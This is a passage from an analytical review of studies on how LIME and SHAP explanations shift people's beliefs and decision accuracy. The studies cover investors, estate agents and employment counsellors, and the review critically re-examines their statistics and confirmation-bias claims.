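Investors who saw the bars gave patience slightly less weight than before (0.029 against 0.037). The increase of 94.6% is relative to the opaque group, whose weight on patience nearly disappeared. The effect on patience is also less certain than the effect on competitiveness. Subtracting one group's change in the table from the other's gives 0.018, about half of the 0.035 from the full regression, perhaps because the regression includes extra control variables. When Bauer and colleagues used a logit model, a regression designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the effect on patience was significant only at the 10% level.

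Investors who saw explanations also gave the prediction itself 26.8% less weight than the opaque group did, though they thought the model was about as accurate. When Bauer and colleagues paid participants for good guesses about its accuracy, the explained group guessed 71.8% on average and the opaque group 70.6%, a difference well within chance. The explanations seem to have drawn attention away from the prediction.

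In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who saw a bar chart of feature importance were 4.9 times as likely to switch from their first decision as participants who saw no explanation. This immediate effect is not surprising. A more interesting question is whether any of it remains when people no longer see the chart.

### What remained after the bars were gone

In the last ten decisions, made without any aid, the group that had seen explanations gave competitiveness 148.6% more weight than at the start and patience 59.4% more. The weight on agreeableness fell almost to zero while the bars were visible, then returned to 0.078, which was not significantly different from its starting value. The group that had seen predictions without explanations showed no lasting change that was significant at the 5% level.

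Bauer and colleagues calculated the 148.6% and 59.4% from the explained group's changes alone, whereas for the aided stage they subtracted the opaque group's changes. Subtracting them here too gives lasting effects of about 137% for competitiveness and 97% for patience. So a little over half of the effect on competitiveness remained after the bars were removed, and the effect on patience did not shrink.

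The shifted weights could still reflect a greater dislike of risk rather than a changed belief, but Bauer and colleagues have a second measure that helps distinguish the two. Right before and after the aided stage, participants ranked the three traits they most wanted to see for one additional borrower. They would see their first choice for certain, their second with 90% probability and their third with 80% probability, which gave them a reason to rank the traits honestly.

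In the explained group, the share who chose competitiveness rose from 56.5% to 74.1%, and the share who chose patience rose from 20.6% to 28.2%. Compared with the opaque group, the increase for competitiveness was clearly significant, while the increase for patience was significant only at the 10% level. Interest in agreeableness did not change significantly. These choices don't depend on a person's willingness to take risks, so they strengthen the case that people changed their minds about which traits are informative. In a June 2021 working paper on the same experiment, Bauer and colleagues use these choices to measure beliefs and report that trust in the model's accuracy influenced how much beliefs changed.

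Bauer and colleagues' instructions to the explained group included an example of how to read the bars, in which a long red bar marked high competitiveness as relatively strong evidence against repayment. The opaque group did not get this example. Some of the effect on competitiveness, the largest in the experiment, could therefore come from the written example rather than from twenty rounds of LIME explanations. The example did not mention patience, whose weight also rose, so it cannot explain all of the changes.

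### Is this confirmation bias?

Investors already thought that competitive people repay less often and patient people more often, and the LIME bars matched both beliefs. Investors also thought agreeableness was the best sign of a good borrower, but the bars suggested it hardly mattered. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people reinforced the beliefs the explanations confirmed and kept the one the explanations contradicted, which resembles confirmation bias.

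The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it looks. The estimated lasting effect on agreeableness is −0.023 with a standard error of 0.016, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 64% to a rise of about 10%, so the data do not show that the belief was unchanged. A significant effect on one trait and a non-significant effect on another also do not establish that the effects differ, and Bauer and colleagues do not report a test of the difference.

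Results for two other traits, openness and extraversion, fit poorly with the idea that people give a trait more weight when explanations confirm their view of it. Investors initially favoured borrowers high in both traits, and the bars tended to point in the same direction, but the explanations lowered the weight on openness by 0.031 and on extraversion by 0.027 (the latter significant only at the 10% level). Both effects are about the same size as the supposedly absent one for agreeableness.

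Bauer and colleagues suggest that people can only attend to a few traits at a time and neglected the rest. This is plausible, but it also offers a different explanation of the main result, which is that traits with long bars gained weight and traits with short bars lost some. Competitiveness and patience had the longest bars and also agreed with what people believed, so the experiment cannot separate this explanation from confirmation bias. Separating them would require a long bar that plainly contradicts a strong belief. The closest case is older siblings, which investors counted in a borrower's favour and the bars tended to count against. The weight on older siblings did not change significantly. Confirmation bias would predict this, but the trait's shorter bars could also explain it.

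The results for agreeableness do support a more modest claim, that the explained group did not fully adopt the model's view. If they had, they would have given agreeableness almost no weight in the last stage, but they gave it nearly as much as before. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), some users of a dashboard with several types of explanation disregarded the ones that conflicted with interpretations they had already formed, although these were interpretations of the model, not beliefs about the world. Bauer and colleagues' experiment with estate agents tests confirmation bias more directly, because it recorded beliefs about individual attributes.

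### The cost in accuracy

Bauer and colleagues counted a decision as accurate if it earned the investor more than the alternative would have. These are the percentages of accurate decisions:

| | Before | With aid | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque predictions | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Predictions with LIME | 60.7 | 57.5 | 56.5 |

The explained group did worse with the model's help than it had done alone. Almost all of the harm in the aided stage came from decisions about borrowers with the highest level of competitiveness. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, the explained group refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% in the opaque group. For all other borrowers, the refusal rates were similar (23% and 19.4%). The decision accuracy that Bauer and colleagues report for the highly competitive borrowers implies that nearly all of those predicted to repay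 did so, which means nearly all of these refusals were mistakes.

One way to make this mistake is to count a trait twice. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model starts from a 72% chance of repayment, subtracts 14 points because the borrower is very competitive, and adds 2 for everything else. The result is 60%, so the investor reads that the borrower will most likely repay. Then she sees the long red bar next to competitiveness and decides to be more careful. If she subtracts another 14 points for competitiveness, which the 60% already includes, she arrives at 46% and keeps her money. Keeping it earns her 10 units, while investing would have earned her 0.6 × 20 = 12 on average.

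If the prediction had been 85%, the same error would have lowered her estimate to 71%, and she would still have invested. In this example, double counting does harm only when the prediction is between 50% and 64%. An investor may have good reason to overrule the model if she has information it lacks, but here the model had used every trait on her screen.

Double counting is an interpretation that the experiment does not prove. Participants saw no probabilities, only the sentence, which was the same for a borrower at 51% as for one at 95%. A long red bar could reasonably suggest that the prediction was a close call, and a cautious investor who wanted better odds than 60% might then refuse without counting anything twice.

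Double counting also can't explain the last stage, where investors had no prediction to overrule. The explained group still invested with only 44.7% of the most competitive borrowers, compared with 54.7% in the opaque group, while the two groups treated other borrowers almost identically. Investors had little reason for this extra wariness, since the most competitive borrowers repaid about as often as the rest (77.4% and 79.8%). That comparison is rough, though, with only 50 borrowers, and competitiveness may matter more in combination with other traits.

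The opaque group's reported accuracy of 62.7% in the last stage is hard to reconcile with Bauer and colleagues' breakdown, in which this group was right about 57.2% of the most competitive borrowers and 62.8% of the others. Since 38% of the borrowers were in the most competitive category, its overall accuracy should be about 60.7%. The same calculation for the explained group gives exactly the 56.5% in the table. The lasting gap is therefore probably about 4 points, not 6, as the regression in the appendix also implies.

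The other qualification is that accuracy in this game depends mostly on willingness to invest. The numbers of decisions in the appendix imply that between 77% and 80% of the borrowers repaid, depending on the stage, so someone who always invested would have been more accurate than both groups and the model. Participants could not discover this because they got no feedback. Any display that made them more suspicious would have lowered their accuracy, whether or not it taught them something false about competitiveness.

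Bauer and colleagues also report a measure that weights repaying and non-repaying borrowers equally, so that always investing scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The explained group trails by less on this measure, scoring 0.58 against 0.61 with aid and 0.52 against 0.55 afterwards. The explanations made people slightly worse at telling which borrowers would repay, but much of the drop in accuracy came from investing less often.

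### How long the change lasts

The session took about 27 minutes on average. Between the last LIME bar and the first unaided decision, participants only guessed the model's accuracy and chose their three traits for one more borrower. So "lasting" here means that the change lasted some minutes. But participants who recognised the ten borrowers from the first stage could have repeated their earlier choices, which would have hidden a change of mind. This makes the shift in weights a little more impressive.

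Other experiments that tested people after removing the help have often found that they learned nothing. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three different questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with help from a simulated AI, and the third without help, so an improvement from the first to the third would show that they had learned the fact.

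Participants who saw a recommendation and an explanation together (251 people) chose better with the help but learned no more than people who had received none. The same happened when participants had to decide for themselves first and could then revise their answer (268 people). Gajos and Mamykina found, with 221 people and again with 300, that participants who saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves chose better and also learned. They suggest that a ready-made recommendation lets people skip the thinking that learning requires. Later work, such as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), examines whether the form of the explanation can make up for this lost learning.

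The investors in Bauer and colleagues' study saw a prediction and an explanation together, and they changed how much weight they gave to borrower traits. Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned nothing from the same combination. The two results are compatible because Gajos and Mamykina measured learning by whether people's answers improved, and people can change their minds about which traits matter without getting better at the task. The investors' decisions got worse, so they didn't learn by that standard either.

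The material also differed. An investor saw a bar for competitiveness twenty times, whereas a participant in the nutrition experiments saw the explanation for a given fact once. The investors also looked at the explanations instead of relying only on the recommendation, and they often overruled it, apparently because of what they saw in the explanation.

*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) used a sequence much like the investment experiment's. It asked 1,200 online workers to tell three species of wild bee apart in photos, labelling ten alone, ten with a model's help and ten alone again. Some saw only the model's prediction, with or without its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either visual concepts marked as relevant or irrelevant, or similar photos from the training data.

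Everyone was more accurate with help, but explanations added nothing to the benefit of the prediction alone. On the last ten photos, all six groups were back to about their original accuracy, though Chiaburu and colleagues note that tiredness may have hidden some learning. Participants did pay attention to some of the explanations, but this led them to accept more of the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw similar photos agreed with it 63% or 69% of the time, depending on how the photos were selected, compared with 47% for those who saw only the prediction.

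This is weaker evidence against the investment result than it might seem. Chiaburu and colleagues measured accuracy, not how much weight people gave to features such as the colour of a bee's abdomen, so they could not have detected a shift like the one for competitiveness. Their explanations also contained no importance scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues did use such scores in their wine, forest and income experiment, and most comparisons also showed no significant benefit once the bars were gone. However, that experiment tested whether people could predict the model's output.

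All of these experiments measured learning within a single session. The longer-term evidence comes from a different task. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged whether information was true, with and without a chatbot. They were more accurate while the chatbot helped them, but their accuracy on new items without it declined from week to week. Conversations about misinformation are very different from LIME explanations of a borrower's traits, and a belief about competitive people might fade faster or more slowly than a skill. To find out, researchers would have to bring the investors back some weeks later to judge new borrowers without the model.

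## Estate agents shown SHAP explanations of apartment prices

In the investment game, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz could only infer what people believed about borrowers from their decisions to invest. In their second experiment, they asked 153 property professionals directly what they believed, before and after showing them the explanations. The participants were German estate agents, valuers and property developers with an average of 13.8 years in the industry, though they rated their experience of estimating apartment prices at only 5.7 out of 10. The researchers had invited about 6,000 professionals through a trade association, according to the article's online appendix, *Supplementary material*. Fewer than 3% took part, and those who did may have been more curious about new tools than their colleagues.

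### Twelve flats and three sliders

The agents estimated asking prices per square metre for real flats. Seven attributes were the same for every flat (for example, all had three rooms, a lift and no garden). The flats differed in three others, which gave twelve combinations: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether there was a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green party voters was below, near or above the city's average.

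In the first stage, each agent priced four of the flats using one slider per attribute. The sliders started at zero, and the price started at 9,600 euros, the average for flats with the seven fixed attributes in Germany's seven main cities. For example, entering +1,000 for the city, −400 for the balcony and +200 for Green voters gave a price of 10,400 euros. Agents also rated their confidence in these figures on a five-point scale.

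In the second stage, they priced the other eight flats by entering a single figure for each. One group worked without help, another saw a random forest's prediction with no explanation, and the third saw the same prediction with a SHAP value in euros for each of the three attributes. Everyone then returned to the original four flats and set the sliders again, without help. They got no feedback at any point.

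Agents earned a point for each estimate within 500 euros of the real asking price, and the ten with the most points won 100 euros each. The points depended on the total price, so agents had only an indirect reason to set each slider carefully. For a single flat, +600 for the balcony and nothing for the city scores the same as nothing for the balcony and +600 for the city. Because agents priced four different flats, such a mix-up was more likely to lose them points, but it was still possible.

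In both slider stages, the agents also divided 100 stars among the three attributes according to their importance for the price. This was the experiment's most direct question about what matters, but Bauer and colleagues report no results from it and base their conclusions on the sliders.

### How far the sliders moved

Agents who had seen SHAP values moved their sliders by an average of 299.1 euros per square metre between the first stage and the third, compared with 165.4 for the opaque group and 166.4 for the unaided group. The explanations therefore made agents move each attribute's slider about 134 euros per square metre further, or nearly 11,000 euros for a flat of 80 square metres.

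These averages show how far the beliefs moved, but not whether they moved towards the explanations. To find that out, Bauer and colleagues used a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 to describe how members of a group can reach agreement by repeatedly averaging their opinions. Here the agent averages her own belief with the explanation:

$$\text{posterior}=a\times\text{prior}+(1-a)\times\text{explanation}$$

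The agent gives weight a to her prior belief and weight 1 − a to the explanation. Suppose she thinks a balcony adds 800 euros, the SHAP value is +200 euros, and 1 − a is 0.25. Her new estimate is 0.75 × 800 + 0.25 × 200 = 650 euros, a quarter of the way from her prior belief to the SHAP value.

The same shift toward the SHAP values can turn a weakly negative belief positive. For districts with many Green voters, the SHAP values averaged about +652 euros. An agent who thought such a district lowered the price by 200 euros would end up thinking it raised the price by about 13 euros (0.75 × (−200) + 0.25 × 652 = +13).

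Bauer and colleagues estimated the weights with a regression of each posterior belief on the prior belief and on the average SHAP value for that attribute. Adding up the coefficients for each group gives these weights:

| | Weight on prior belief | Weight on SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Opaque predictions | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Predictions with SHAP | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The pull of about 0.25 that Bauer and colleagues report is the difference between the last two rows. Comparisons between rows are more informative than any single number. DeGroot's rule would require the weights in a row to add up to one, but these do not because the regression estimates them separately. The noise from setting a slider twice also lowers the estimated weight on the prior, so the 0.78 in the first row does not mean that unaided agents gave up a fifth of their beliefs.

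The eight predictions usually contained enough information to work out what each attribute contributed, but few agents in the opaque group seem to have done so. The weight in that group was only 0.12, and the group did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Much of the information in the SHAP values was therefore already implicit in the predictions, but it hardly affected beliefs until it appeared as a figure next to the attribute.

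The exact weights are less certain than they appear in the table. The regression controls for the total price that the agent entered in the last stage, which is 9,600 plus the values of her three posterior sliders. That total therefore includes the number that the regression explains, which could distort the weights in either direction. The simple comparison of 299 euros with 165 does not have this problem.

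The sliders and the SHAP values also start from different averages. The sliders start from the average for flats with the seven fixed attributes, while SHAP normally starts from the model's average over all kinds of flats. About 60% of the flats in the data had a balcony, but the share is probably higher among recent buildings with lifts. A balcony scores lower where more flats have one, as the earlier example showed. An agent who knew the market perfectly might therefore correctly set her slider to +50, then see a SHAP value of +200 and make her answer worse by moving towards it.

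Some agents in the explained group may also have simply repeated the euro figures they had just read, without believing them.

### When the explanation contradicts the agent

The investment game had left open whether people accept explanations more readily when they agree with them. To test this, Bauer and colleagues looked only at the explained group and counted an explanation as confirming if the average SHAP value had the same sign as the agent's prior belief. This was the case for 49.6% of beliefs. They also separated beliefs that agents held with high confidence (4 or 5 on the scale) from the rest. The estimated pull of the explanation was:

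| | Opposite sign | Same sign |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Less confident beliefs | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Confident beliefs | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Across all beliefs, the pull was 0.303 when the signs differed and 0.166 higher when they matched, a significant difference. The increase was 0.301 for confident beliefs, which was also significant, and 0.107 for less confident beliefs, which was not.

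Bauer and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is stronger for firmly held beliefs. But, as with the borrower traits in the investment game, they do not report a test of whether the two estimates, 0.301 and 0.107, differ. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a difference of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.12, which is not significant even at the 10% level.

The table does suggest, more narrowly, that explanations contradicting the agent had less pull on confident beliefs. Their pull was 0.344 for less confident beliefs and 0.145 for confident ones, a difference that is significant at the 5% level by the same rough calculation. Explanations that agreed with the agent had practically the same pull on both, so the whole gap between confident and less confident beliefs comes from the contradicting explanations.

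Both calculations treat the 708 beliefs as independent, although they came from only 59 agents, who gave twelve each. Bauer and colleagues call their standard errors robust but do not say that they accounted for similarity among each agent's answers, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

Matching signs are also a crude measure of agreement. If an agent puts the effect of a balcony at +100 and sees +650, her belief counts as confirmed even though she was far off. An agent who enters −50 and sees +50 was nearly right, but this counts as a contradiction. In the appendix, Bauer and colleagues therefore try a stricter definition, which counts a belief as confirmed only if it is closer to the value shown than to zero or to the nearer end of the slider.

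Under the stricter definition, the overall asymmetry disappears (−0.123, not significant). It remains for confident beliefs (0.231) but reverses for less confident ones (−0.324), where contradicting explanations influenced agents more. Bauer and colleagues describe their main insights as robust to this definition. The result for confident beliefs is, but the general claim that agents favoured explanations that agreed with their beliefs is not.

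The stricter definition gives better evidence that confidence matters, since the gap between 0.231 and −0.324 is unlikely to be due to chance. But it puts ambiguous cases in the confirming group. If an agent's prior is +600, the SHAP value is +650 and her posterior is +620, it is nearly impossible to tell whether she followed the explanation or kept her belief.

The results may also depend on which attribute a belief concerns. An agent is likely to be surer about how prices differ between Frankfurt and Cologne than about how they relate to Green voters. If most of the confident beliefs concern the city and most of the others concern voters, comparing confident beliefs with less confident ones partly compares the two attributes. The regressions adjust for the person and the flat, but the article mentions no adjustment for the attribute.

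### Confirmation bias or reasonable doubt?

Confident agents gave more weight to explanations that agreed with their beliefs, which can fairly be called "confirmation bias". Bauer and colleagues also use the term to mean that this was irrational. They argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, would not weight an explanation by whether it agrees with her beliefs.

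This is correct under a simple set of assumptions. Say that the agent's best guess is m, with a standard deviation of s to express her uncertainty, and that the explanation is e, with a typical error of t. If both uncertainties follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' rule gives a new best guess of

$$\frac{t^2}{s^2+t^2}\,m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\,e$$

This is DeGroot's rule with a = t²/(s² + t²). The weights depend on how sure she is and how accurate the explanation is, but not on whether e has the same sign as her own estimate.

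But the formula assumes that she knows how accurate the explanations are. In practice she has to judge their accuracy, partly from the explanations themselves. If an agent with fourteen years' experience sees an explanation in which balconies lower the price of flats, she has good reason to question the program. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) make a stronger point in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*: two people with different background beliefs can see the same evidence and change their views in opposite directions without either breaking the rules of probability.

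Invented numbers show how much this can matter. An agent believes that a balcony adds 600 euros, give or take 200. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the explanations are sound, with a typical error of 200, and a 20% chance that they are worthless, in which case any figure on the slider is equally likely. After seeing e, her probability that they are sound changes from r = 0.8 to

$$r'=\frac{r\,p(e\mid\text{sound})}{r\,p(e\mid\text{sound})+(1-r)\,p(e\mid\text{worthless})}$$

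If the explanation is +400, r′ rises to 0.96. She would move halfway towards an explanation that she knew to be sound, so the pull is 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48. If the explanation is −200, r′ drops to 0.34 and the pull to 0.17. Repeating the calculation for an agent who is much less sure, give or take 600 euros, gives:

| | Explanation of +400 | Explanation of −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure agent | 0.48 | 0.17 |
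| Unsure agent | 0.83 | 0.77 |

So an unbiased agent can give agreeing explanations much more weight than contradicting ones when she is sure, and only slightly more when she is unsure. This partly resembles what Bauer and colleagues found. But the unsure agent in the example follows every explanation much more than the sure one does, whereas the real agents gave agreeing explanations the same weight however confident they were. Reasonable doubt can explain why the agents resisted contradiction, but something else must have kept the less confident ones from learning more.

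Bauer and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy being right and feel distressed when they are wrong, but they did not measure either feeling. They asked the agents who saw explanations to rate the explanations' accuracy from 0 to 100%. If doubt about the source played a role, agents whose firm beliefs the explanations contradicted should have given lower ratings. The article does not report this comparison, and lower ratings would not distinguish doubt from distress, since someone who hates being wrong may also decide that the source is bad.

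Bauer and colleagues do not report how close the confident beliefs were to the market. Knowing this would help, because an agent who keeps a correct belief despite a misleading score has done her job well.

They also warn that selective learning could widen the differences between people who start with different beliefs. Their estimates suggest that whether it does depends on those starting beliefs. For example, two confident agents might put the effect of many Green voters at +500 and −500 euros, then see an explanation of +650. With pulls of 0.45 and 0.15 towards the explanation, they end up at about +568 and −328, so their disagreement shrinks from 1,000 euros to about 895. If they start at +100 and −100 instead, they end up at about +348 and +13, and their disagreement grows from 200 euros to about 335. Both agents move in the same direction in each case. The article does not report whether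 the agents' beliefs as a whole spread out or converged.

### A flat in Chemnitz

At the end, every agent priced one more flat without help. It was in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, and the model's training data contained no flats from there. Bauer and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would apply what they had learned about Frankfurt and Cologne. They call this a spillover. These are the average estimates in euros per square metre:

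| | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | 4,752 | 5,231 |
| Opaque predictions earlier | 5,141 | 4,600 |
| Predictions with SHAP earlier | 3,140 | 6,092 |

Compared with the opaque group, agents who had seen SHAP values gave much lower estimates for districts with few Green voters (significant at the 5% level) and higher estimates for districts with many (significant only at the 10% level). Both differences were in the same direction as the SHAP values, which had averaged −613 euros for districts with few Green voters and +652 euros for districts with many.

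The Chemnitz prices are evidence that the agents did not merely repeat remembered figures on the sliders. The explanations had not covered Chemnitz, and the agents entered a whole price for it, yet the Green vote still affected that price. The agents had not confused the markets either, since all three groups priced Chemnitz far below the 9,600 euros they had seen as the average for the big cities.

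The effect is suspiciously large, though. If agents had accepted the SHAP values completely and applied them unchanged in Chemnitz, the two kinds of district would have differed by 1,265 euros. In the explained group they differed by 2,952, even though the agents thought flats in that market were worth about half as much. The agents had moved their sliders only part of the way towards the explanations, so applying those beliefs in Chemnitz should have produced a difference well below 1,265 unless they already believed in a large one, and the unaided group's difference was only 479.

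Chance probably exaggerated the result. Each agent gave one estimate, and each combination of the three groups and three levels of Green vote had only 17 agents on average. The standard errors of the two effects are around 900 euros each. In an experiment this small, an estimated effect usually has to be large to reach significance, so the true spillover may be much smaller. There was no sign of spillover for the balcony, the other attribute that varied in Chemnitz.

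Bauer and colleagues also split the agents by how much they had changed their beliefs about Green voters. The explanations had large effects in both kinds of district among the 81 agents who had changed their beliefs most, and small, non-significant effects among the other 72. We would expect this if the new beliefs caused the spillover, but the split leaves only about nine people per combination. It also sorts agents by something that happened after they saw the explanations, so those who changed their beliefs most in the group shown explanations may be different sorts of people from those who did so in the other groups.

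It is unclear whether the spillover did any harm. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the real asking prices, but one estimate per person is a weak test of accuracy. Bauer and colleagues say the most important predictors of price in Chemnitz differ considerably from those in Frankfurt and Cologne, so carrying over the pattern looks like a mistake. For an agent who knows nothing about Chemnitz, though, using a pattern from other cities might be better than having none.

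### Explaining how two settings differ

If people carry what they have learned from one setting to another, an explanation could state where the two differ. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, cite the spillover that Bauer and colleagues found as a reason to develop such explanations. They start from a linear explanation, in which each attribute has a weight, and multiply the weight by the attribute's distance from its average, as in the balcony calculation for SHAP. They then describe the weights for a second setting as changes to the first:

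$$w_{\text{new}}=A\,w_{\text{old}}+b$$

When the cases change, such as to flats in another city, A leaves the old weights unchanged and b adds to or subtracts from them. If having many Green voters adds 650 euros in Frankfurt and 150 in Chemnitz (invented figures), the user learns that the effect is 500 euros smaller in Chemnitz. When the outcome changes, A multiplies each weight. In one of Wang and colleagues' displays, body mass index has a similar influence on the predicted risks of diabetes and heart disease, age is 1.6 times as influential for heart disease, and average blood sugar has a much smaller effect on heart disease, in the opposite direction. When the attributes change, A converts the old set into the new one, such as body mass index into height and weight.

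The method fits the weights for both settings together and penalizes every change from one to the other. Most weights therefore stay almost the same, and the user has only a few exceptions to remember. However, the explanation may describe each model a little less accurately than a separate explanation would.

Wang and colleagues first watched 16 students work with predictions of two related outcomes. Students who got no explanation for the second outcome tended to reuse the weights they had learned for the first. One student mentally multiplied the new attribute values by the old weights. This is also a spillover, but it affects what people expect a model to predict rather than what they believe about the world.

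In two larger experiments, people predicted the output for cases about health risks or air pollution in two settings. The outcome changed between settings in one experiment, with 400 online participants, and the attributes changed in the other, with 222. People who saw how the settings were related generally predicted the second one best and were better at stating how the weights or attributes corresponded. But they did not consistently do better than people who were simply shown the second setting's own weights. When the attributes changed in the health task, the two groups were about equally accurate in the second setting. Some of the students found the combined display too complicated, and the online sessions took more than an hour.

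Neither experiment covers the situation in Chemnitz. Wang and colleagues left out changes from one group of cases to another because earlier work had studied them. They tested how well participants understood the models but didn't ask what participants believed about disease or pollution. Their method also needs a model for the second setting, and the agents had none for Chemnitz. Without one, a designer can only say where the explanations apply. The instructions to the agents already did this by describing the SHAP values as contributions to predictions for flats in the big cities.

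## Employment counsellors whose beliefs conflicted with the model

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2023), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied people doing their ordinary work, unlike the estate agents, who priced flats in a single session with little at stake. For nine months from October 2019, 156 counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union used a model to judge which newly registered jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment, defined as being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. The service already required them to assess this risk for everyone who registered.

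### What the counsellors saw

The researchers trained the model with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reports 95 attributes. All counsellors saw the model's risk score and its rating of low, medium or high. They could keep the rating or replace it with their own. They then rated their confidence in the final answer from 1 to 5.

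At three of the six job centres, 79 counsellors also saw a panel of six attributes with the largest SHAP values. For a high rating, the panel showed the six that had raised the risk most, for a low rating the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating three of each. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres were the control group and saw no panel.

### Finding a conflict without asking anyone

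The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs about each attribute from the control group's cases instead of asking counsellors directly. They used the lasso, a kind of regression that drops attributes that contribute little.

One regression related the model's predictions to the candidates' attributes, to approximate what a counsellor might learn by watching the model. Receiving a social integration subsidy counted most towards a prediction of long-term unemployment (coefficient 1.163), and college education also counted towards it (0.127). Another regression related the same attributes to how counsellors changed the ratings. Counsellors were more likely to lower the rating of someone with a college education (0.464) and less likely to raise it (−0.389). All the evidence about conflict comes from this attribute, the only one on which counsellors and the model seemed to disagree.

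The counsellors may disagree with the model less than it seems. If the model adds 10 points of risk for a degree and a counsellor thinks it should add 2, she will lower the rating even though she agrees that a degree raises risk. The model's coefficient also measures the difference between people who are alike on the other attributes, so graduates could do better than other jobseekers in general and still do worse than non-graduates of the same age on the same benefits.

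Ratings also have a ceiling, so counsellors can only lower a high rating, and any attribute that pushes ratings up leaves more room for downward changes. This can't fully explain the result, because the subsidy pushes ratings up much more and is not on the counsellors' list. However, the subsidy is among the attributes linked to downward changes in the 2022 analysis, so the list seems to depend on how the researchers ran the regression. The inferred belief is also an average over the control group, which the researchers attributed to different people at other centres.

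### The loss of accuracy

In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. They treated a final rating of high as a prediction of long-term unemployment and medium or low as a prediction against it. Changing a rating from high to medium could therefore make it right or wrong, but changing it from medium to low did not affect whether it was correct.

The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high. The researchers also knew which six attributes the control group would have seen, so they could compare the same kinds of case with and without the panel:

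$$\text{Accuracy}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1E+\gamma_2C+\gamma_3(E\times C)+\gamma_4\,\text{Risk score}+\text{quarter}+\varepsilon$$

E is 1 at centres with the panel, and C is 1 if college education was, or would have been, among the six attributes. The estimate of γ3 is −0.104 with a standard error of 0.030, which gives a 95% interval from about −16 to −5 percentage points. Adding up the coefficients gives the accuracy in each situation, in percentage points relative to the top left cell:

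| | College not among the six | College among the six |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 0 | +3.1 |
| Panel | −3.5 | −10.8 |

So accuracy was 3.5 points lower with the panel when it omitted college education, and 13.9 points lower when it included college education. The 10.4 points are the difference between these two gaps.

The panel cannot change who finds work, so it can lower accuracy only by changing which high ratings counsellors overrule. If the panel caused the whole 13.9-point difference, it led counsellors to get about 14 more answers wrong per 100 college cases, because they overruled the model more often, overruled it in the wrong cases, or both. Wan and colleagues do not report how often each group overruled the model.

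Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs*, reported that explanations in this field intervention had a negligible effect on decision quality and slightly raised confidence. The negligible effect is consistent with harm limited to a minority of cases. The paper also probably came too early to use the outcomes from that December.

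### How attention could cause the harm

Wan and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy in terms of attention. Their argument has four steps:

1. An explanation picks out a few attributes from many and draws attention to them.
2. If the counsellor disagrees with what the panel implies about one of them, the disagreement stands out and takes mental effort.
3. She therefore pays less attention to other relevant attributes and gives too much weight to the disputed one.
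4. Her final assessment gets worse.

For example, the model might rate a 58-year-old graduate on the subsidy as high risk. Without the panel, the counsellor considers his age and the subsidy and agrees. With it, she sees a college degree listed as a reason for the high rating, thinks this is wrong, and lowers the rating. But his age and the subsidy might have justified a high rating even if the model had ignored his degree.

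The researchers cite psychological work showing that people give more weight to whatever stands out when they make judgements, but they did not measure the counsellors' attention. Their data might allow a test of the third step. If the account is right, the final ratings should depend less on age and the subsidy when college education is on the panel. They do not report this comparison.

The best available evidence comes from a second regression, which separates the ratings counsellors kept from those they overruled. Its coefficients imply that control counsellors' overrides were correct about 27 points more often in college cases than in other cases. With the panel, this advantage was only about 5 points. Control counsellors seem to have been fairly good at identifying the graduates who would find work, and the panel may have led counsellors who saw it to react to the words "college education"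 instead of to the individual person. That fits the attention account. But the panel may also have changed which cases counsellors overruled, so the two sets of overrides are not strictly comparable.

### Simpler accounts

The control group's accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher in college cases, which is good evidence that these cases were not harder. The regression also adjusts for the model's risk score.

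Counsellors might also know things that the data omit. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about who would find work. Such information could explain why the control group's overrides of graduates did comparatively well, but it would not explain why decisions got worse when the panel appeared unless something about the panel stopped counsellors from using it well. Wan and colleagues accept that in other settings a conflicting belief could contain useful information and improve decisions, and that an organisation cannot tell in advance whether it will help or harm.

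Counsellors may have objected to the model's reasoning rather than been distracted. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, online participants decided on real loans with the help of a model's predictions of default. They were more likely to overrule its profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. A counsellor may likewise reject a rating because she thinks it unfair or absurd to count a degree against someone. She may also take such a strange reason as a sign that the model is unreliable, as an estate agent might if a model lowered a price because of a balcony.

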